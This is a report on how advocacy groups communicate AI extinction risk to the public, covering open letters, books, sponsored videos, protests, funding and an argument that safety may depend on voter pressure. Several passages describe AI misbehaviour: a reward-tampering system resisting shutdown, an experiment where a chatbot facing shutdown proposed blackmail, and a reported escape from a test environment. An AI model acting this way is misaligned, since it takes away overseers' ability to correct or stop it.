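# Public Communication About AI Risk, and Whether Existential Safety Needs an Informed Public

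## What public communication about AI risk is and how it began

Public communication about AI risk is the attempt to persuade people outside the AI field that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or permanently take away humanity's power over its own future. Campaign groups, research institutes and video makers all do it, and most of the work is recent. For roughly a decade, people worried about this danger talked mainly to researchers, company staff and officials, and many thought a public campaign would backfire. They now disagree about whether to campaign, and the dispute is at least as much about how laws are made as about how AI works. Some still think a campaign would backfire, while others believe that governments will not act until voters push them.

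### The claim in dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In this report, existential safety means keeping that risk from AI acceptably low. Most versions of the argument concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Several companies are openly trying to build it.

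In 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained the worry with an example from machine learning. Developers often train a system by reinforcing whatever behaviour raises a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. This works well inside a game, but a far more capable system with access to the outside world could raise the number by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. Doing so would still satisfy the objective it was trained on. The system might behave this way only once it was capable enough to succeed, so it could look safe in testing and go wrong after release. Companies racing each other to release might also skimp on precautions. The feared result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Karnofsky listed deliberate misuse,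 for instance by authoritarians or terrorists, as a separate danger.

People who accept this reasoning still disagree widely about the odds. In 2016, Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely but worth attention because of the stakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, considers an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend work on the most advanced systems. Many specialists accept neither view. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. The article cites no survey to support this, and the absence of imminent danger would not rule out danger from later systems.

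These odds affect whether people think safety needs an informed public. Someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred may be content with better testing, which officials can arrange fairly quietly. But people who expect extinction by default see little use in anything short of a halt, which is much harder to get without a political fight.

### Awareness, concern, salience and political will

Awareness here means knowing that some people say AI poses an existential risk, whether or not one believes them. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about AI. Salience is how high they rank the issue among all others, either unprompted or when they vote.

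*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she came across posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction, and stopped abruptly. A hypothetical neighbour might read the same posts and tell a pollster that evening that AI worries her a great deal. At the next election, she might choose between the candidates on rent and health insurance, without ever looking up what either of them thinks about AI. She would have awareness and concern without salience, and a politician would not lose her vote by ignoring AI.

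Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

Political will is the readiness of people who make and enforce policy to act even at some personal sacrifice. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, describes it as a ladder. Officials on the lowest rung know that serious people see a big problem. Those on the second are convinced of the risk, and those on the third actively push for safety. The few at the top push even when it requires sacrifice or leaves them isolated. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) by July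 2026, and roughly three of them had reached the top.

The same essay distinguishes changing what officials believe from changing how much voter support they lose by not acting, two processes that campaigners often conflate. Either can happen without the other. A minister may be privately convinced but do nothing because no voter would notice, while a legislator who thinks the idea is science fiction may back a bill because constituents keep calling about it.

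### From the inside game to the outside game

Campaigners call private work with companies, officials and experts the "inside game". Examples include working on an AI company's safety team and briefing a senator's staff. The "outside game" is public pressure through media campaigns, petitions and protest. An organisation can do both. Open letters fall somewhere between the two, because experts sign them and the public reads about them in newspapers.

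At first, people working on AI risk communicated almost entirely with each other and with potential recruits. MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years they stopped assuming that such AI would be benign. They then spent most of two decades on technical research and on talking to people who might do more of it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the start of major funding to 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark helped to found. The following year Karnofsky started a programme on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and by 2023 the programme had made $330 million in grants. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations. The Philadelphia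 Inquirer reports that people who started out in them found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

Donors had reasons for not involving the public. Karnofsky feared that drawing public attention to the risk would produce crude media coverage, which would bring premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed such regulation would then refuse to discuss the risk at all. He believed some of this had already happened. He also thought regulation in 2016 would probably do more harm than good, since AI systems at the time posed little danger.

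Another reason was that hardly anyone thought it could work. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the objections she had heard to trying to slow AI down. People told her that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors, let alone a real fraction of humanity. They also said that slowing American companies would hand the lead to less careful ones elsewhere, and that agitation would offend the staff of AI companies, who were useful friends of the safety community. Grace found it odd that the same people met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political obstacles as proof that nobody should try.

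Campos and Schiff add that the framing of the problem left the public with little to do. A person who worries about animal welfare can stop eating meat, but a person who worries about AI has no equivalent if safety depends on advanced computer science. They note that AI risk had low public salience until it "exploded into public attention".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and on 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would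 not stop voluntarily. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. A week later, the institute clarified in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not calling for a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use. The letter also argued on democratic grounds that decisions about developing powerful AI should not rest with "unelected tech leaders".

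On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy. Experts found it awkward to voice the most severe worries, and the organisers wanted a list of names to show them how many others shared those worries. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had just left Google to speak about the dangers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that the pause letter had asked to stop, also signed. Supporters who announced it online in *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that Meta was missing.

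A sentence that commits its signers to nothing is easier to sign than a call for a six-month halt, which probably explains some of the difference. But Campos and Schiff credit much of the news coverage to the company heads' signatures, which they see as a result of long personal ties between the safety community and the industry. If they are right, one of the biggest public moments of 2023 depended partly on private influence within the industry.

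The reaction changed minds within the field. MIRI reported that the public and policymakers had responded more sensibly than it expected. An article by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's site for a week. At a Senate forum that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking guests for their probability of doom. MIRI began to prioritize policy and communications over research, and by 2024 its stated objective was a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. One staff member disagreed with the change in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

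For a while the inside game also seemed to be working. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the British government's institute for testing AI models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Then official interest cooled. Britain had hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by the time the series reached Paris in February 2025 it had become the "AI Action Summit". The American vice president, JD Vance, began his speech there with the words "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Shivaram 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on responsible AI. The United States did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation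 in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The Trump administration also rescinded Biden's order.

Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, mentions changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition as possible causes. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, describes the change from an adviser's point of view. In 2023, politicians wanted experts to explain the new technology to them. Two years later, the politicians had their own opinions, and the experts had become just another group of lobbyists, with few allies.

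Some people concluded that advocates were addressing the wrong audience. Ruthenis, in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), argued that researchers and American officials had already made up their minds, and that the people still worth informing were the general public, most of whom had never heard the argument. Readers replied that researchers revise their views on this all the time. The claim about officials has also held up poorly. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had discussed the subject, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months.

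Industry spending gave campaigners another reason to seek wide public support. In August 2025, a network of political action committees backed by AI investors and executives launched with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour the industry. Meanwhile, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who had founded a nonprofit to study how AI could evade human control, decided that the field now had plenty of such research but too few people to explain it. Through 2025 and 2026, safety groups began to pay popular video makers, and a few activists went on hunger strike. In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign with plans for cinema screenings.

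### What "needed" can mean

The question "Is public awareness needed for existential safety?" can mean several things. "Needed" may mean that awareness is necessary, so there will be no safety without it; that it is sufficient, so safety will follow once people know; or only that it helps.

Few people claim that public awareness is enough for existential safety, because a law that voters demand still needs officials to enforce it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the EU's AI Act could result in no meaningful penalties even for companies that plainly break it. The main disagreement is over whether awareness is necessary or only helpful, and this affects how donors choose what to fund. If awareness only helps, a donor has to compare a video campaign with whatever else the same money would buy, but if it is necessary, no number of private briefings can replace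 it.

"The public" is an equally loose term. It can mean everyone, voters, or an attentive minority who write to their representatives and remember how those representatives voted. A politician in a close race may have more to fear from two thousand people who would switch sides over AI than from two hundred thousand who are mildly uneasy about it. Influencing many people slightly and influencing a few people deeply are therefore different strategies, although both count as raising awareness.

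The need for broad public demand also depends on the goal. The most modest goal is testing rules, under which developers or governments examine powerful models for dangerous abilities. Britain's testing institute came largely out of insider work, with no mass movement behind it, so broad public demand can hardly be necessary for a measure of that size. However, the two letters had made headlines a few months earlier, so public attention may have played some part. Keeping such measures may be harder than getting them, as the revocation of Biden's order suggests.

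A national licensing law, which would require companies to get permission before building or releasing a powerful system, would cost the industry far more and would need a majority in a legislature, which both lobbyists and voters can influence. ControlAI, the British campaign group behind *Superintelligent AI*, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. That requires the consent of several governments, including China's, which does not answer to voters. Public demand in the democracies might be necessary for a ban but far from sufficient.

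Some campaigners treat the public's agreement as part of the goal. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, with 134,015 signatures so far, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A person can hold that people have a right to be asked about a risk to their lives even if asking them changes no law, so evidence about what sways legislators is not relevant to that argument.

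There are three broad positions on these questions. The first is that governments will not take difficult action against powerful companies until voters demand it, so safety depends on an informed public. The second is that informing officials and experts is enough, or should at least come first, because a fairly small number of people decide policy. The third, held by Leicht among others, is that a mass movement would do harm, because crude slogans would dominate it and unworkable demands would confuse the policy debate.

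Many people hold parts of more than one view. The head of CeSIA wants far more effort to go into persuading officials, but grants that public pressure also matters and declines to rank the two. Ruthenis wants the general public informed as soon as possible, but thinks the street protests by the campaign group PauseAI came too early, because people who first hear about AI risk through a fringe protest may be harder to persuade later.

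## How the organisations reach the public

Few people go looking for arguments about human extinction, so groups that want to spread them have to place them where people already are, such as in a newspaper or on a popular video channel, or attract attention with a march. The groups differ in what they want people to do once convinced, from signing a one-sentence statement to running a local branch for years. Most of the available numbers come from the groups themselves, often in appeals to donors, and very few measure whether anybody changed their mind.

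### Press, books and advertising

The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit, works mainly through the news media. Its staff write opinion pieces for general newspapers and magazines, chiefly to make readers aware that the risk exists. Unusually, they have tried to measure this awareness by showing survey participants an article or a news clip and checking whether more of them listed AI among the likely causes of human extinction afterwards.

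To get press coverage, an organisation needs something that editors will treat as news. A reader replying to Ruthenis's *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* advised campaigners to get Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell into the biggest outlets they could, and to create more "media moments" like the two open letters of 2023. Hinton's Nobel Prize was another such moment. The same reader recalled that Hinton once made news just by raising his estimate of the chance of doom from 10% to between 10% and 20%. A small group with no famous scientist has much less to offer an editor. ControlAI counts 18 media pieces in 2025 that resulted from its work, but this count doesn't measure their readership.

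MIRI chose to reach the public with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. It explains to general readers how superintelligence could wipe out humanity and why its authors think a halt is the only remedy. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and readers can pledge on its website to march on Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. A book usually reaches fewer people than a successful video, but it gives its authors a reason to appear on other people's programmes. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, interviewed one of them without sponsorship, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

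MIRI's November 2026 campaign, Do Not Accept, takes the opposite approach by leaving out nearly all of the argument. The institute and a creative agency, Don't Panic, made a short film for cinemas and planned outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's message is that AI companies have exposed the public to a risk it never agreed to. The film directs viewers to a website where they can refuse that risk.

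On the discussion forum LessWrong, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc argued that it never defines superintelligence or explains why superintelligence threatens everything we love, so its emotional appeal only persuades viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. One reply was that many people respond better when the feeling comes before the argument, and that *The Terminator* had already taught viewers to connect AI with danger. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, which seem to have nothing to do with the Terminator. Another reader thought any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that hardly anyone cares. This last argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it would hold even if the film persuaded no one. The campaign was only days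 old, and nobody in the exchange had any data.

### Statements and signatures

Signing a statement takes a minute, and campaigners can show politicians how many people have signed. The Future of Life Institute, for example, reports about 134,000 signatures on its call to prohibit superintelligence.

The Center for AI Safety collected the names of scientists and chief executives in 2023, and recruited YouTubers for its 2026 campaign, Team Human. Signers of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". They also enter a postcode, which the organisers use to send the signature to the signer's own representative. The representative therefore hears from a constituent, which probably helps the campaign more than an anonymous total would. The Center also planned to deliver the full list to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn.

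Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers, but people can subscribe to a channel without signing its owner's petition. The total appears to come from adding up channels, so someone who follows five of them is counted five times. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, accounts for 83 million of the total. Several of the others run gaming or family channels, and many of their viewers are too young to vote.

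The creators' reasons for joining vary too. The maker of Joseph's Machines cites a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped from a test environment and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole says she signed to protect the environment and is also concerned about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Only the first reason has much to do with loss of control, and a legislator who receives a signature cannot tell why the person signed.

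Some statements seek endorsements from organisations instead of individuals. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. These allies share broad priorities, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, but the newspaper points out that they do not necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears. A teachers' union can reach its members through people they already know, which no AI safety group can do, but its message will probably focus on schools.

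Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate group with more than 50 member organisations. One of the coalition's projects is to run campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

### Borrowed audiences

The videos ControlAI posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and the first months of 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. In 2025 the group worked on 14 videos with creators who, by its own count, have more than 20 million subscribers in total.

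ControlAI sponsors YouTube creators, who commonly earn money this way. Like a company advertising a product, it gets roughly one video's benefit from the trust of an audience the creator has spent years gathering.

An organisation can instead build its own channel, which takes longer but leaves it in charge of the content. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and employs Wiblin, did this with AI in Context. The channel's first long film, in 2025, dramatised a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive by the end of the decade, and millions of people watched it. So an advocacy group can attract an audience with its own videos, at least when it treats film-making as a main job. 80,000 Hours still hopes first that people will change careers. Wiblin suggests that everyone else tell friends and colleagues frankly about their worries, post the same views online, and contact elected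 representatives. He believes that bot farms are flooding social media with posts against regulation, and that only large numbers of real people can correct the impression these posts leave on journalists and officials.

Other groups train or fund people who already make videos. For eight weeks in early 2026, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen creators, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about romance novels. The fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a "digital media accelerator" and says on the application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

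At the fellowship's closing event, Ladish said it had taken him a while to learn how to discuss extinction with people outside the field, who don't know terms like "mesa-optimizers" and don't want to learn them. He practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that telling them "I think we might all die" got their attention.

The results of this outreach are mostly measured in view counts. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI safety, described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the idea of using blackmail to prevent it. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. If changing one word of the title produced most of those views, the count measures how many people clicked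 and is little evidence of what they believed afterwards.

Green himself is a better example. He took ControlAI's sponsorship, interviewed an author of MIRI's book, and gave the subject more airtime than almost any presenter with a similar audience. Afterwards he told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously. He was well aware of the issue and somewhat concerned, but not convinced. Few of his viewers are likely to have spent as long on the question. They may have come away about as persuaded as he was, or more so, or less, and the 1.8 million views don't show which.

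### From a view to a letter

ControlAI has the most explicit plan for getting viewers to put pressure on politicians. It describes its work in three steps: informing millions of people, helping tens of thousands of them contact their representatives, and briefing hundreds of policymakers. By these rough figures, only a small fraction of the people it informs go on to contact a representative.

Suppose a nurse in Leeds watches the sponsored SciShow episode. It has 1.8 million views, though some are repeat views or come from countries where ControlAI has no campaign. Most of the other viewers do nothing further, but she follows the link and subscribes to ControlAI's newsletter, which has more than 121,000 subscribers, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*. She opens some of the issues over the next few weeks, and eventually clicks through to a page that helps her contact her member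 of parliament and sends a message.

Few viewers go on to write to a lawmaker. The two sponsored videos for which ControlAI has given the press figures drew 3.4 million views in total. Even if everyone who ever used the group's contact page had come from those videos, fewer than 3% of views would have led to a message. The true share must be lower, because the newsletter, the press and a dozen other collaborations also brought people to the page. The sponsorship may still have been worth the money. ControlAI says its supporters sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers in 2025, and it now reports over 195,000 in the United States alone. The number of senders is smaller, in the tens of thousands, since one person who writes to two senators and a representative accounts for three messages.

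PauseAI has a similar tool, Activoice, which lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. Before introducing it, the group had no way to track participation. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes accept that most of these emails will not be especially persuasive. They think professional advocates make the argument and the emails show that voters care, so representatives look at how many arrive and how much effort they took. Wiblin puts more weight on effort, and urges people to telephone or turn up in person. A one-minute tool produces more emails, but each is weaker evidence of how much its sender cares, and an experienced office can usually recognise a form letter.

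Without such help, people may not write to politicians at all. An Australian volunteer who replied to da Rui and Fournes spent about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, a member of staff said that no constituent had ever raised AI before. The volunteer had seen surveys in which about four-fifths of Australians worried about AI's harms, so found this hard to believe, and only later concluded that concern does not lead people to contact politicians. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and offers to send an experienced member to meetings. Another volunteer, in Tasmania, was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. A letter seems to have more effect when few other people are writing, so each one would probably matter less if the campaigns persuaded many more people to write.

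The nurse's MP might now agree to a briefing, which would be part of ControlAI's private work with legislators. Or the nurse might get no reply and decide not to try again. ControlAI has started local Citizens Chapters to keep people like her involved.

### Protest and local chapters

PauseAI, which began in 2023, puts most of its effort into long-term public involvement. Its national groups, in more than 15 countries, recruit volunteers and train them to speak to politicians and journalists, hoping that some will start new local groups. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, according to da Rui and Fournes. The French chapter, the most developed, has over a hundred paying members and its own staff.

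Its most visible work is protest. A handful of people came to the first protest, in May 2023. In February 2026, about 300 marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, in what the organisers call the largest AI safety protest up to then. They had organised it with groups that campaign on the present-day harms of AI, and they report that people who came because of those harms supported a pause by the end of the day. Da Rui and Fournes see a march as a signal of how large and serious the group's support is, but 300 people in London is not many. The photographs may have had more effect than the turnout. The Wall Street Journal, The Guardian and other papers illustrated articles about general public worry over AI with pictures of placards demanding a pause, so readers who had never heard of the group saw its demand.

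Organisers also have little control over a march's public image. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The protesters had gathered to oppose the AI race, but AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a woman in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner.

Stop AI deliberately breaks the law. Its members have barricaded the entrances to OpenAI's offices, knowing they risked arrest. They planned to use the necessity defence in court, arguing that they had committed a minor crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried this with mixed results. Stop AI hoped that a win would let its members keep blocking the doors, and wanted to show worried members of the public that they could act. PauseAI stays within the law and tries to look mainstream, because it thinks a reputation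 for defiance would put ordinary people off joining.

Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is organising in the states that vote early in presidential primaries, where volunteers can ask candidates in person what they would do about AI. It does not rely on street protest. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. In August, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director. The group planned a day of action for 14 November, when volunteers around the country would give a presentation about AI risks. The group's near-term goal is for whoever wins the 2028 election to take serious executive action early in 2029.

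The group says the useful measure of its progress is whether volunteers stay, take on responsibility and build teams that can run without staff, and that it is too early to tell. It also says that its chapters may grow too slowly to matter by 2028, and that people who are angry about scams or job losses may not want to organise around loss of control. PauseAI has already met the second problem. A director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI.

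Smaller groups try to spread awareness without building chapters. Marketing professionals set up the Seismic Foundation, which studies how the public ranks its worries about AI. In November 2025, John Sherman, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, launched an organisation for "AI extinction risk communications for the general public", according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

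Katja Grace, who in 2022 catalogued the field's objections to slowing AI, proposes a membership group called Firebell in *Memo* (2026). People would join by endorsing a short statement that calls AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. She has not yet settled on the final statement. Members' only task would be to "make noise", which means telling others and recruiting more members. They could write to friends, talk to their families at Thanksgiving, wear bell-shaped earrings, ring actual bells across a city at 8pm, or ring them outside a lab when it takes a dangerous step. A leaderboard might track who had recruited the most people.

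Firebell asks governments for nothing specific, and Grace thinks a single simple statement would keep the message from changing over time. Such a group would be easy to join, and its membership would be a fair measure of how many people were willing to express alarm publicly, though it wouldn't show what they wanted done.

### What the groups want governments to do

Many of the demands are for restrictions that would end on similar terms, once there is good evidence that people can control the systems in question. The demands differ more on where the restrictions should begin.

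PauseAI wants to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually through a binding treaty. On a plain reading, that would stop the work the leading companies are doing today. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence itself. A government could in principle adopt that ban and still let companies improve today's models, up to whatever limit the law set. MIRI's researchers have drafted an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), that would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using current, safe applications.

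Team Human asks for a slowdown, in which governments would track specialised AI chips and set up a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. "Slow down" is the easiest of these phrases to agree with, partly because it does not specify by how much. The campaign mixes the three ideas on its website, where it demands a slowdown, endorses the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, and cites a poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause and a ban.

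Binding rules on AI companies are a milder demand than a worldwide ban, and it is easier to find politicians who will support them. The British parliamentarians who support ControlAI's campaign have called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but their call does not include the worldwide ban that the group asks the public to support. Humans in Control wants companies and governments to be responsible for harm now, and a verifiable international agreement later.

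The groups also disagree about which other causes to take up. Local opposition to data centres, much of it environmental, had become a large movement by 2025. ControlAI refuses to support moratoriums on building data centres because it believes they do not address extinction risk and that a ban only works if it covers everyone. Humans in Control discusses data centres alongside child safety and surveillance, and hopes to lead people from those issues to concern about loss of control. PauseAI ran a 2026 campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job" with the same aim, but it objects to being called "anti-AI" and complained when Transformer used the label.

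Some of these demands are partly tactical. PauseAI US, which is separate from the international PauseAI, advocates a treaty but expects most of the benefit to come from widening the range of policies people consider reasonable, so that more moderate measures can pass. da Rui and Fournes want a pause, but also say that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They would drop the pause if they found a better option. Supporters who march for a pause may not realise that some organisers would count a testing law as a success.

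### Money and staff

These are small organisations. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, and PauseAI US has three. The international PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 across all its countries since 2023. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend that much on video creators in six months. Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million by 2023, more than 500 times PauseAI's total, although over a longer period and for a much wider range of work.

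In mid-2026, PauseAI expected to run out of money that October. According to da Rui and Fournes, the group could survive on $300,000 a year, hire organisers and a policy director with $1 million, and pay for advertising for the first time with $3.5 million. Fournes is more than 80% confident that a tenfold increase in funding would produce a large and effective movement within two years.

ControlAI estimates in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give it a concrete chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a few years, and that more money would keep improving its odds beyond $500 million. The piece was originally titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. A reader objected that the only support for the 10% was a footnote in which ControlAI admitted that the probabilities came "mostly"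 from gut feeling, and asked for past forecasts that the group had got right. ControlAI changed the title, and the reader withdrew the complaint. The spending plan may be sensible, but a donor should not treat the 10% as an estimate in any strict sense.

Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (November 2026) calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, and arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety given the urgency of their work. Gates wants donors to act within weeks, and says groups short of money become cautious and stop attempting ambitious things. Gates founded one of these groups, and most of the descriptions in the article are unverified accounts from the groups themselves.

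The budgets support the claim that this work gets little money, but they don't show that it deserves more. They would be small whether donors had overlooked a good opportunity or had examined it and turned it down, and both have probably happened. Many donors avoided public campaigning for years on principle, but some people have more specific objections. One reader of PauseAI's appeal refused to give to either PauseAI organisation because the head of PauseAI US had made personal attacks on social media. Another read the same posts and thought she was probably doing some good.

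Money for AI safety politics is no longer scarce. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that political action committees favouring AI safety had become major election funders, while their main industry-backed rival had received no new donations in the previous quarter. A committee can spend a large sum on advertisements in a few weeks, whereas a local chapter needs modest sums for several years and has less to show a donor after the first.

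Two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supports the movement, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in it risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose things that would hurt them. Humans in Control accepts donations from ordinary employees of the leading AI companies but not from founders or top executives.

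## The case that safety depends on an informed public

Campaigners who want voters to know about AI risk usually want this because they think governments will not stop AI companies otherwise. Few of them write the argument out step by step, but it runs roughly like this.

1. Companies competing to build superintelligence will not stop by themselves.
2. Only governments can make all of them stop.
3. Elected officials will not take on such powerful companies unless voters reward them for it or punish them for failing to.
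4. Voters do not yet rank AI high enough to do either.
5. Communication can make them rank it high enough, in time to matter.

If all five premises are true, and safety requires the companies to stop or slow down a great deal, existential safety is impossible without an informed public. Someone who thinks better testing would be enough can accept all five premises and still see no need for a campaign.

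Pollsters can check the fourth premise directly. Researchers can test the third by comparing what legislators do when voters care about an issue with what they do when voters don't, although no legislature has yet had to decide whether to halt superintelligence. The first two are mostly forecasts of how companies and governments would behave under pressures they have not faced. Experiments can test only part of the fifth. They can show whether a video changes a viewer's answers to a questionnaire, but whether enough viewers will change their votes in time depends on when superintelligence might arrive, which nobody knows.

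If each of the five premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. That would still leave a decent case for campaigning. If officials sometimes act without voters' support, public awareness isn't necessary, but it may make action much more likely.

### Companies that cannot stop alone

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began saying they wanted to slow down, but the race continued. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace on 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had also asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

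In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, explain this with a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can share a stag if all of them keep to their posts. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, but hunters will take it if they doubt the others will stay. For an AI company, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead it gains by racing on.

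Whether a company is better off slowing down can depend on how much it trusts its rival to slow down too. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a company assigns a value of 4 to both slowing, 3 to racing while its rival slows, 2 to both racing, and 0 to slowing while its rival races. If it thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better only when p is above two-thirds. If the value of racing while the rival slows rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better however much the company trusts its rival.

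In a stag hunt, the players need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang think that assurance would require a way to verify that everyone has slowed down and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom a company has engaged to check its compliance with thresholds it wrote itself. If a trusted outside body could provide the assurance, the second premise is too strong, because the companies might slow down without a law.

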